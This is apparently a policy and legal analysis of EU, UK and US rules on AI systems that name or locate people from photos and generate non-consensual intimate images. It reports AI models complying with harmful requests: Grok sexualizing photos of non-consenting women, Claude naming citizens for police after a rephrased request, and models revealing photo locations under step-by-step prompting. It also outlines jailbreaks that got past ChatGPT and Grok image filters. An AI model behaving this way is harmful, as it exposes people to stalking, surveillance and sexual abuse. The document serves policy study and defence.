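Central banks decide what a banknote looks like, and they change it only every few years. They could add a mark solely for detection and give software makers a way to find it. Gun designers have no reason to cooperate. Some have mocked gun control groups by putting the groups' names and logos on their designs, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026).

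A forger also has much less freedom than a gun designer. A forged note must look like the real one, so the forger wants to copy the artwork that carries the mark. Removing the mark takes extra work and may spoil the copy. A printed gun only has to fire, and its designer can change the outside of a part considerably without affecting how it works.

The central banks could achieve a lot by persuading a few companies, including the maker of Photoshop, the leading image editor, and several large manufacturers of computer equipment. But industry estimates put the number of 3D printers at more than 3 million worldwide, some costing only a few hundred dollars. The EFF notes that determined buyers can also build their own from widely available parts, and these machines won't contain a detector unless the buyers install one. This makes a voluntary agreement less useful for 3D printers and also weakens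 a sales ban.

Finally, few people have a lawful need for a sharp full-size copy of a banknote, so a false positive does little harm. A designer illustrating an article about inflation can usually find another image if Photoshop rejects the first one. By contrast, people use 3D printers to make pipes, brackets, tool handles and aircraft parts, which a gun detector may confuse with gun parts. Opponents of the California bill included aerospace companies, the repair company iFixit, the ACLU's California branch and the National Rifle Association.

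A typed request to a general AI model is more like a gun part than a banknote, because it carries no mark and a user can often reword it and still get the same answer. But a developer that hosts its own model has one advantage over a printer manufacturer, since it can update the detector for every user at once.

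## Naming or locating a person from a photograph with a general assistant

Suppose someone photographs a stranger at a tram stop, uploads the picture to a general assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and asks, "Who is this?" To answer from the face alone, the assistant has to perform biometric identification, which the EU AI Act restricts. If the user asks "Where is this?", the assistant can ignore the face and examine the tram, the paving and the shop signs. The Act's biometric rules do not cover that request, although the answer may help a stalker find the person.

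### When naming a stranger counts as remote identification

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose is to identify people, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. An assistant that names a stranger in a photograph clearly meets one part of this definition, the lack of active involvement, because the stranger did not step up to a sensor and may not know the photograph exists.

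An assistant uses biometric data if it names a person by recognizing their face, but not if it only reads a conference badge or looks up which footballer wears the number on a shirt. The user gets the same name in each case, so an inspector who saw only the conversation might not know whether a rule on biometric data applied.

The reference database is a harder question because an assistant can recognize a face in two ways. One is to send the picture to a search tool that compares it with faces on the web. In *Biometrics*, the European Commission's page of draft examples, one example of remote identification is a system that compares a picture from the internet or a security camera with internet pictures indexed in a database. The database can be a "transformation" of biometric templates taken from websites, so the operator need not have kept the original photographs. An assistant connected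 to a face search engine comes very close to this example.

The assistant may also name a person, such as an actor, without searching any database if its model was trained on thousands of captioned photographs of them. A regulator could argue that the model's weights are a transformation of faces from the internet, but that stretches a phrase apparently written for search indexes, and the draft does not settle the point. The gap probably matters more for celebrities than for the stranger at the tram stop, whose face is unlikely to appear often enough in the training data. Identifying famous people is not exempt, however, and the European Commission also counts software that picks out public figures in broadcasters' archives.

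### The intended purpose of a product sold for everything

The last element is intended purpose, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A provider that never mentions naming strangers might seem safe. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) gives the reasoning: the user decides what to do with a multi-purpose tool, so the user, not the provider, defines its purpose in regulatory terms.

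Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) makes that position much harder to defend. It covers systems whose documents describe them as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". Unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them and the system counts as high-risk, particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Merely excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing effectively promote it.

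For example, a company might advertise an assistant that can answer any question about any picture, and forbid face identification only in its terms of service. Under the draft, that assistant would probably be a high-risk identification system. The company could avoid this classification by stating the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. It would also help if the assistant reliably refused to identify faces, because that would make identification less feasible.

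Few providers would want the high-risk label for this operation. A police unit can arrange for two people to confirm each match, as the Act generally requires, but the provider of a consumer chatbot cannot. In practice, paragraph 12 would therefore push providers to exclude face naming altogether.

Two days after publication, Smith (2026) wrote in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* that the change overturned the classification some had assumed for general assistants. DLA Piper describes the paragraph as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for rebuttal. Many providers promote their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, so they cannot easily disclaim the high-risk uses in those fields. William Fry, another law firm, tells providers in *EU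 publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* that contractual exclusions need "coherent operational substance".

A provider could also plausibly argue in court that the Commission has merged two concepts that the Act's text keeps separate. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as falling outside the intended purpose, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what falls inside it. The Commission's reading still has a good practical justification, because otherwise a provider could choose its own legal category with one sentence that hardly any customer reads.

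A security company might build a tool on a general assistant to name people in shop camera footage, even though the assistant's provider had excluded that use everywhere. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can become subject to the provider's obligations. The security company would then have to manage the risks and document the system as if it had made the assistant itself.

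Article 25's provision on changed purposes covers only systems that have not already been classified as high-risk. If paragraph 12 already makes a general assistant high-risk, the security company has not changed its classification, and the provider may keep obligations that DLA Piper thinks belong with whoever directs the use. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve this. Neither provision does much about a lone stalker, because the Act's duties for users do not cover personal, non-professional activity and, in practice, regulators will not ask a stalker for technical documentation.

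None of this is settled. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and took comments until 23 July, but it had not adopted the final version by early December. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some providers already restrict this operation voluntarily. *MultiPriv* (2025), a benchmark of how models handle information about individuals, includes tasks that require a model to re-identify someone. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused these tasks at high rates in both English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at intermediate rates, and most open models refused only occasionally. All of these models are more than a year old, and a refusal rate does not show whether a model would have given the right name. But the results suggest that a developer can make a general model refuse this operation fairly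 consistently.

### How accurately assistants locate photographs

Researchers have tested requests to locate a photograph much more thoroughly than requests to name the person in it. They call this task geolocation and test it on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They usually remove the location data that a phone stores with each photograph, ask the model for an address or coordinates, and measure the distance between its answer and the true location.

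In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared how well models and ordinary people could work out where a photograph was taken. They took 500 photographs in California with iPhones, including pictures of private homes and staged selfies, and asked 13 models, "Where is it?" They gave the same task to 268 people recruited online, who could search the internet but had less than six months' experience with such tasks.

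| | Gave a usable address | Median error | Within 564 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (without extended reasoning) | 23.4% | 9.6 km | 4.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |

The median error covers only photographs that received an address, while the last column is a share of all photographs. GPT-4o therefore has the lowest median error partly because it answered so rarely. When it answered, it was within 564 metres nearly half the time. GPT-5 answered six times as often and located about three times as many photographs within that distance. Pictures of homes were harder to locate than pictures of people in public places, but the best models still located them more precisely than a guess at the city would.

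A model with a low median error can also make very large mistakes. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test on 300 images in which the Chinese model Doubao had a median error of 2.2 km but a mean error of 212.7 km, so a few of its answers were probably on the wrong continent. A stalker with several photographs of the same person could discard answers that disagree with the rest.

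How accurately a model can locate a photograph depends heavily on the kind of photograph. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on four sets of pictures. The best, GPT-4.1, placed 61% of one set within 1 km. That set resembled social media posts, and about 85% of its pictures contained text, such as a shop name. On street-level images from around the world, the same model got within 100 km only 11.6% of the time. Captions also help. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested models on Korean street scenes. With the image alone, the best model came within 100 metres for just 3.5% of them. When a caption gave explicit clues to the place, the leading models came within 1 km more than 45% of the time.

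Newer models need fewer obvious clues. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from six regions of the world, with famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the location removed. The models first listed visible clues, such as plants, building styles and street furniture, then used them to narrow the location from a region to a point. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photographs within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, for about 17 cents per photograph. GPT-5 mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within those distances, for about 12 cents per photograph.

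The researchers found that broad features such as climate and terrain mostly indicated the region where a photograph was taken, while small local details indicated the street. People who post pictures seldom check for such details. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the clues models relied on most included licence plates, street signs and the local style of rubbish bins.

General models may now be better at working out where a photograph was taken than software built for the task. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where or Who?*, found that in most standard tests, more than half the pictures came from photographers whose other work was in the reference data. A specialized system could therefore score well by recognizing the photographer's habits instead of the place. When the researchers rebuilt two of the tests so that no photographer appeared in both the test and reference data, two general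 models with no special training rose to first and second place on both. A law that required licenses only for dedicated geolocation products would not cover the strongest tools.

### Whether assistants hold back for private people

A careful human expert might name the street where a holiday picture of a monument was taken but refuse to do the same for a photograph of somebody's child at a school gate. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, tested whether models make this distinction. They collected 1,200 real photographs, most of them sensitive in some way, and had people decide whether a model should give the exact location of each, only the city or country, or nothing useful. They then asked 14 models where the photographs were taken.

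The best model, OpenAI's o3, matched the human decision for 49.7% of the photographs. GPT-5 revealed too much for 47.6% of them in reply to a simple question. That rate is probably lower for everyday requests, because the researchers selected difficult pictures. The human decisions also followed guidelines that the researchers wrote, though two annotators applying them separately agreed well.

The models were better at identifying the right level of detail than at keeping to it in their replies. When GPT-5 was given the guidelines and asked to pick the right level from a list, it chose correctly 64.7% of the time. When it simply answered the question, its replies matched the right level 45.3% of the time. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, found a similar gap inside four smaller open models. They trained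 a simple statistical test to predict the right level from a model's internal activity just before it answered. For one Qwen model, the test was right for 58.8% of photographs, while the model's replies were right for 39.9%.

Chen and colleagues then used that internal signal to adjust the models as the models wrote their answers. If the signal indicated a private scene, the software shifted the model's internal activity toward the pattern typical of vaguer answers. This reduced over-disclosure by another Qwen model from 43.6% to 30.7%. Adding a written privacy policy to the prompt barely helped that model. The same policy cut over-disclosure by a Llama model from 40.7% to 23.9%, but nearly doubled the share of photographs for which the model said too little, from 20.6% to 40.7%.

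Better training or steering can reduce the problem, but nobody has shown a method that reliably separates private photographs from harmless ones. An ordinary prompt can also be enough to get an answer from a model that was reluctant to give one. When Luo and colleagues asked models to reason step by step through the visual clues first, without using a jailbreak, GPT-4o gave an address for 74% of the photographs it had previously failed to place, and Claude Opus 4 did so for 94%. Most of the new addresses were far from the correct location.

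The same researchers also tried an outside filter, Meta's general safety classifier Llama Guard 4, which did no better. It consistently labelled the requests as safe, which is understandable because the words "Where is it?" are not dangerous. A classifier for this operation would have to assess the picture.

### Data protection and stalking laws

Several laws apply to a person's location, but they regulate how data is handled or how people act, and do not forbid a machine to work out a place from a picture. Luo and colleagues point to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which treats location data about an identifiable person as personal data. California's Consumer Privacy Act gives extra protection to "precise geolocation", data that can place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres). The researchers used that distance as their measure of a serious leak.

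It is less clear whether a model's guess would count under the California statute. The definition covers data derived from a device, which clearly includes a phone's GPS signal. An inference from the shape of a roof fits that definition less easily, even though a phone took the picture. A home address is ordinary personal information under the same statute, however the company obtained it.

The GDPR and the California statute mainly address organizations. They may require the company that runs the assistant to justify its use of personal data or delete it on request. But the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, and the California statute applies to businesses, so a man who uploads his former partner's photograph will often fall outside both.

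Stalking laws do apply to him, but usually at a later stage. The main federal statute in the United States requires an intent such as to harass or intimidate, and a course of conduct, which means at least two acts. A single question to an assistant would rarely be enough. In 2019 a man in Japan worked out where a singer lived partly from the reflections in her eyes in selfies, and police arrested him after he had assaulted her. He did this without a modern AI assistant, so the operation is not new, but assistants now offer stalkers a skill that previously took patience and practice. Shi and colleagues cite an official estimate that 2.7 million people in the United States were stalked with technology that year.

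### What Anthropic's surveillance cases add

A provider's own rules can go further than these laws. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude for non-consensual surveillance and profiling. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows that the company's record of enforcing this rule is mixed. The report describes surveillance operations, most of them linked to governments, that the company disrupted between January and July.

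One operator, apparently working for Chinese state security, used Claude to track and recruit Uyghurs in Syria. Claude helped locate specific people and businesses, drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, and translated the replies as they came in. It declined requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest. When the user rephrased the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

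Two groups linked to Iranian security agencies ran 16 accounts between them. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling, but it helped build many of their tools, including a browser extension that secretly collected people's identities from social networks. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write software for intercepting communications on all three national mobile networks, which have about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system runs on local computers with local models, so the ban did not disable it.

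The company acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". It says it chose these cases because they were notable, so they cannot be used to estimate how much surveillance goes undetected. In the cases it found, investigators generally relied on offline monitoring and banned the accounts afterwards.

The cases also show that such a programme depends little on naming a face or locating a photograph. Claude mostly translated, summarized, sorted posts and wrote code, so a perfect block on both operations would have left most of that work unaffected.

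### The same request from a journalist and a stalker

When a picture of a burning building spreads online, a journalist may need to find out which street it shows before publishing it. The journalist uploads the picture and asks, "Where is this?" A stalker uploads a picture from a victim's social media account and asks the same question. Neither has to give a reason, and if the assistant asked for one, the stalker could claim to be a journalist.

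Yang and colleagues avoid the question of intent by judging the picture. They base the ideal answer on what the person who shared the photograph would probably have wanted. This works well for a selfie in a back garden. But under their guidelines, a model should withhold the location of politically sensitive events, such as protests, to protect participants. Protest pictures are among those that journalists most need to verify, so a model following a rule based on the picture would refuse some of the people with the best reasons for asking.

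Earlier researchers proposed a fixed limit on precision, so that an assistant would name the city but nothing more precise. That would frustrate most stalkers, who usually know the city already. It would also make the assistant nearly useless for verification, and for a traveller trying to find the café in an old photograph. Trusted access could restore exact answers for newsrooms and rescue services, but it would probably exclude freelancers and volunteers who do similar work without an employer to vouch for them.

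People can also protect their own pictures. Shi and colleagues built a tool that changes a few small details in a photograph to suggest a different, plausible place. It reduced the share of photographs that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of their true location from 25.7% to 3.8%. The tool doesn't help a person photographed by a stranger at a tram stop, who never has the picture to edit. If many people used it, it would also fill the internet with photographs containing deliberately false evidence of where they were taken, which would make journalists' work harder.

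Intent is also a problem for face naming, since a journalist may want to identify a soldier in a video. But a provider can refuse to name people from their faces and keep nearly everything else its assistant does with pictures. This does hurt some legitimate users, including blind people who want to know which of their friends is in a photograph. With location, harmless requests are far more common, and harmful ones look just like them. Lawmakers could reasonably require general assistants to refuse to name strangers from their faces. A similar ban on locating photographs would block many travellers and researchers for each stalker it stopped, and the stalker could still use an open-weight model. In Grainge and colleagues' 2025 tests, the best open-weight model placed 36% of the social-media-style pictures within 1 km of their true location.

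## The European ban on generating intimate images without consent

A request to undress the person in a photograph is much easier to recognize as harmful than a request to find where it was taken. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that undress people in pictures without their consent, and a companion ban covers child sexual abuse material. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added both bans to the Act. They apply to general models as well as to "nudifiers", the websites and apps built to undress people in uploaded pictures.

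### The Grok images and the vote

The European Commission's November 2025 draft was meant to simplify the AI Act and postpone parts of it, and it included neither ban. In March 2026, national governments, acting through the Council of the EU, added a ban on nudifiers, and the European Parliament added a similar one, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

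Nudifiers had been spreading for years, but Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, thinks the largest wave of public attention came from Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's X. From late December 2025, users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to redraw the women in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 such requests in ten minutes. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them and partly with seven more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized pictures in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in swimwear as sexualized, and it did not establish how many pictures showed real people who had not consented.

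X limited the tool to paying subscribers on 9 January and announced a few days later that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes. Nine Reuters reporters then gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told it that the people shown had not consented. It produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and in 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly the same requests. These rates can't be compared directly with the count of 2 January, which came from strangers' public requests. But Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing such pictures in large numbers, so the restrictions apparently worked best where the results were public.

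Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. Ireland's data protection authority opened its own in February. They had to rely on laws about illegal content, platform risks and personal data, because none of the laws they enforce directly banned systems that generate intimate images without consent.

Parliament approved the amended regulation on 16 June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*), and the Council followed on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, but providers had until 2 December to adapt their systems to the bans.

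### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) puts the ban on generating intimate images without consent in Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act. The ban applies to systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. Such generation or manipulation is lawful only if the person gives free, specific, informed and explicit consent to it. Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. The only exception to that ban is for people who have a defence under national law, such as police investigating a crime.

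This definition describes an output, so a classifier can check much of it. Under Recital 12, the part of the preamble that explains the bans, realism depends on the person's face, voice or body, not the scene. A convincing nude of a named actor standing on Mars would count, even if the body looked nothing like hers, but a cartoon of her would not. Recital 12 also lists the intimate parts, including exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, and leaves out partial nudity that does not reveal them.

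Many of the Grok pictures probably fell outside the ban they helped bring about, because an image of a woman in an ordinary bikini does not show her intimate parts, however much it humiliates her. She may still have a claim under data protection law or national laws on the use of her image. The lawmakers chose a boundary that software can detect fairly well, but it leaves out a common form of the abuse.

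Consent is harder to check because nothing in a picture shows whether the person agreed to it. The European Parliament and Council expect a system intended to make intimate images to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. A general model can avoid the problem by refusing to make realistic nudes of anyone identifiable. That would prevent an adult performer from editing her own pictures and rule out some medical uses, but it would affect nearly nothing else the model does with images. The ban does not require such a broad refusal. For example, it permits medical simulations with consent, and in an emergency it allows doctors to use such a system for a patient who cannot consent.

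Under Article 5(1b), editing an existing intimate picture does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the body and leaves the nature of the sexual activity unchanged. The recital gives the examples of brighter lighting, a new background and an added heading. This exception might also cover putting a colleague's face on a performer in a pornographic video, since that exposes no more skin and does not change the activity. A regulator could reply that the face swap generates new material about the colleague. Given the purpose of the ban, that is surely the better reading, but the article does not expressly settle the question.

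### When a provider breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) sets a test for providers, the companies that put a system on the market or into service, rather than banning every system that could produce a prohibited picture. Almost any capable image model could produce one, so such a ban would have removed general image models from the European market.

A regulator first considers the system's intended purpose. If that purpose is to make prohibited images, the provider has broken the ban, even if another part of the product has a filter. If the system has a different purpose, the regulator asks whether its design, training or features make prohibited images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A single image that nobody can reproduce would not meet this condition. If the condition is met, the provider still complies if it has reasonable and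 adequate safeguards, which must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

A provider can choose among the safeguards that Recital 12 lists, such as refusal training, classifiers and abuse detection. The chosen safeguards must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited images. The assessment of these safeguards includes foreseeable attempts to get around them.

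The recital's wording is softer than the article's "reliably prevent", and courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them. Neither text gives a number for how reliable the prevention must be. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one prohibited image. If the filter stops 99.9%, the chance is still nearly 10%. A provider can lower these chances by suspending the account after the first few blocked attempts, so a regulator would need to assess the whole system and not only how often the filter stops a single request.

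The state-of-the-art test also depends on what competitors achieve. Grok's January results would have been hard to defend because three rivals refused the reporters' requests. If every company's filter failed against the same trick, each company could argue that it had matched the state of the art, but it would still have to show that its measures had reduced the risk enough.

### When a user breaks the ban

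The Act calls someone who uses a system under their own authority a deployer. The European Parliament and Council prohibit a deployer's use of a system only if the purpose is to make the forbidden material. A photographer who retouches holiday pictures with a poorly protected image editor breaks no rule, even if the editor produces a nude by accident. Someone who bypasses a well-protected model's safeguards to make a nude image of an ex-girlfriend has the forbidden purpose.

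The Act excludes personal activity, so the ban probably does not cover everyone who uses an app to make intimate images without consent, although Stanciuc writes that it does. Criminal law is more likely to apply to most people who make such images of a classmate or a former partner. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize making such images and then making them accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. States have until June 2027 to comply. Someone who makes an image and keeps it on their own phone may fall outside both the ban and criminal law, unless their country's law goes further than the directive.

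### A dedicated nudifier

If a website advertises on its front page that it undresses people in photographs, its intended purpose is clear. An operator who argues that the service is only for people who have agreed would need evidence of that agreement from the person in the picture, not just a box ticked by whoever uploaded it.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main step to comply with the law was a checkbox or a pop-up warning about consent. In a test of ten sites with one photorealistic picture, none rejected it because of its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed a nude result for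 free.

The person in that picture was not real; the testers had generated the image with AI to avoid violating anyone's consent. Because the ban protects only identifiable people, the results do not strictly prove that a site broke it. A site could claim that it recognizes real people and would have refused to process a picture of one. This is hard to believe of sites that rely on a checkbox, but the test cannot rule it out. Mantzarlis therefore concludes that regulators need either full access to how the sites process uploads or legal protection for tests with photographs donated by real people.

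The ban clearly applies to nudification websites, but it is hard to enforce against them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one of the ten websites seemed to have gone offline, and that it was governed by Estonian law.

### A general image model with imperfect filters

If a chatbot can draw and edit pictures for any purpose and its provider has tried to stop it from making nudes, its intended purpose is not to make prohibited images. Whether the ban applies then depends on whether users can reproduce such images and how good the safeguards are.

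OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT are an example of what a provider can install. According to Malwarebytes, text classifiers are supposed to block harmful requests before the model generates an image, and a separate reasoning model then checks the finished image before the user sees it. In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, got violent and sexually explicit images past both checks. OpenAI added new measures, but the researchers could still defeat them with small changes to the request, according to TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026). In July, the same method worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

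The UK government's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that it could override the safeguards of every AI system it tested, across a range of harmful requests (BBC, via MyJoyOnline). If one successful jailbreak were enough to break the ban, no provider could lawfully offer an image model in Europe. The words "sufficiently reduce" suggest that lawmakers did not intend so strict a rule.

The ban also requires an image to show an identifiable person or a child, so a jailbreak that produces a nude of an invented adult violates the company's policy but not necessarily the law. Another Mindgard method, from February, came closer to producing prohibited images. It began with tasteful nudes of nobody in particular and ended with public figures' faces on explicit ones. Providers can add an extra check at that last step, where the user supplies a real face or name. Editing an uploaded photograph of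 a clothed woman to make her naked should be easier to block than nudity in general, because the system can compare the original with the edited version before returning it.

A provider in OpenAI's position would probably comply if it could show that such requests rarely succeed and that it makes repairs quickly after each report. Speed matters because the article requires correction as well as prevention. A provider that blocked only the exact wording in a researcher's report and left obvious variants working for months would be in a weaker position. A regulator can learn little about success rates or repair times from published reports of successful attacks. These reports show that an attack can work, but seldom how many attempts it took or how many ordinary users find it, so the provider's own logs will be the most useful evidence.

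### A downloadable image model

Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, was released in 2022 with an output filter in its accompanying code. The filter converted each finished picture into a list of numbers, compared it with stored lists for 17 sexual concepts, and blacked out the picture if any similarity exceeded a threshold. Users could disable the filter by changing a line or two of code. Such a small change is hardly a "significant technical modification" under the European test, so such a filter would probably not be an adequate safeguard on its own.

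Cleaning the training data leaves no safeguard to switch off, but it can remove too much. For the next version of Stable Diffusion, the developer removed images that software had rated as possibly sexual. The developer set the threshold so strictly that it also discarded many harmless pictures of people, then loosened it about two weeks later after users complained.

Users can also restore capabilities that the developer removed. A small add-on file, trained on a few dozen pictures, can enable an image model to produce a new style, a particular face or an explicit subject. Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute reported in 2025 that nearly 35,000 model variants for depicting particular people, 96% of them women, were available online and had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total. Training an add-on looks like a significant modification, but the regulation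 doesn't indicate how to treat loading one that somebody else has trained, which takes only a few clicks.

The lawmakers made allowances for developers who give up control of their models. If someone gets around the safeguards, the corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and Recital 12 names open-source releases as an example. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, but it can improve the next version or remove a dangerous one from its own page. Köver adds that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as a new system. AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, had warned that making the original developers answer for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and favour the largest companies.

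The AI Act's usual exclusion for free and open-source software does not apply to the practices banned in Article 5. However, a developer who publishes only a model's weights could argue that the ban does not cover them, because it applies to AI systems. The Act's original preamble explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. On this reading, someone who builds a nudifier website on downloaded weights is plainly the provider of an AI system, but the developer who published the weights may not be.

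At least two of the websites that Mantzarlis tested sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Regulators can act against those websites under the intended-purpose test without deciding whether Alibaba did anything wrong. They can do much less about a person who runs the same model at home. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommended in October that the EU extend the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

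### Testing for child abuse material

To show that a safeguard works, a provider has to try to defeat it and count the failures. When the test involves images of adults, volunteers can agree to be depicted, as the Reuters reporters did. When it involves child sexual abuse material, every failure creates an illegal image, and no one's consent can make it legal. A developer who ran 1,000 attempts and found a 2% failure rate would have made 20 such images.

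Developers have therefore mostly relied on indirect tests. They can run written requests through an input classifier without generating any images, or check separately whether a model can produce adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, but the separate tests do not measure how often it would. United States federal law has no general exception for safety testing, which gives companies a good reason not to measure that rate directly, even if they want to know it.

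In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorize AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model will produce this material, under conditions meant to keep the results secure. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would give named testers a defence they can rely on before they begin, and let outside specialists check a developer's claims.

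The European approach gives testers less certainty. Recital 13 lists red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, among the legitimate activities that the ban should not prevent. But the exception applies only where national law provides a defence. A developer in a country without such a defence could satisfy the AI Act by testing its model and still risk prosecution for possessing the output. This is a serious weakness in a rule that requires safeguards to work "demonstrably", and the EU could fix it with an authorization scheme like the British one.

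### The American rule on publication and removal

The United States acts later, when someone publishes the image. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This includes a "digital forgery" that a reasonable viewer could not tell from an authentic picture. Threatening to publish an image can also be a crime. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors generally have to show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

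Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The statute does not prohibit offering a nudifier or making an image without showing it to anyone.

A rule against publication applies no matter what tool made the picture. It covers pictures made with open-weight models on home computers and ordinary photographs from a former partner's phone, neither of which the European ban handles well. It also avoids the question of how good a filter must be. Critics, including the EFF, object that a platform with 48 hours to act will tend to delete lawful pictures too, because the statute protects good-faith removals and sets no specific penalty for false requests.

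The main disadvantage of relying on the removal of images is that the victim first has to find them. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such content, 46 of whom were women, or roughly one in six women in the Parliament. Manipulated sexual images of eight members were online at the time. More often, a website had a page with a member's name and a portrait or biography next to a link to a nudifier, and 22 members appeared on such pages. There may be no forged image to remove until a visitor makes one, so only a rule on the tool or its advertising can help in these cases.

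EU law sets no fixed deadline for removal, which Shultz and colleagues count among the reasons Europe's existing rules fail victims. A ban on generation reduces the number of new images, and a removal deadline covers those that filters miss or that people generate on their own computers. The UK has adopted a 48-hour deadline too.

### Who enforces the ban, and what remains open

A provider that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities share enforcement of the ban with the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The AI Office is solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and the Commission supervises AI built into the largest online platforms. The Commission would therefore generally supervise a chatbot like Grok, while a national regulator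 would supervise a small nudifier.

Some of those regulators are barely ready. Ireland's AI office was five months old when the ban began. In Austria the Green party, Grüne (2026), complained that the government had still not named an authority. Germany's Federal Network Agency has more than 40 new posts to cover all its work under the AI Act.

On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to limit the spread of nudifier apps. Mantzarlis found that nudifier websites also rely on companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate. Pressure on these intermediaries may achieve more than a fine that an anonymous operator abroad never pays, though it can make a website harder to find without shutting it down.

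No court has yet ruled on the bans. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices do not cover them. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission announced draft guidelines that do, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Until the Commission adopts a final version, providers of general models have to judge for themselves how far a safeguard must reduce the risk.

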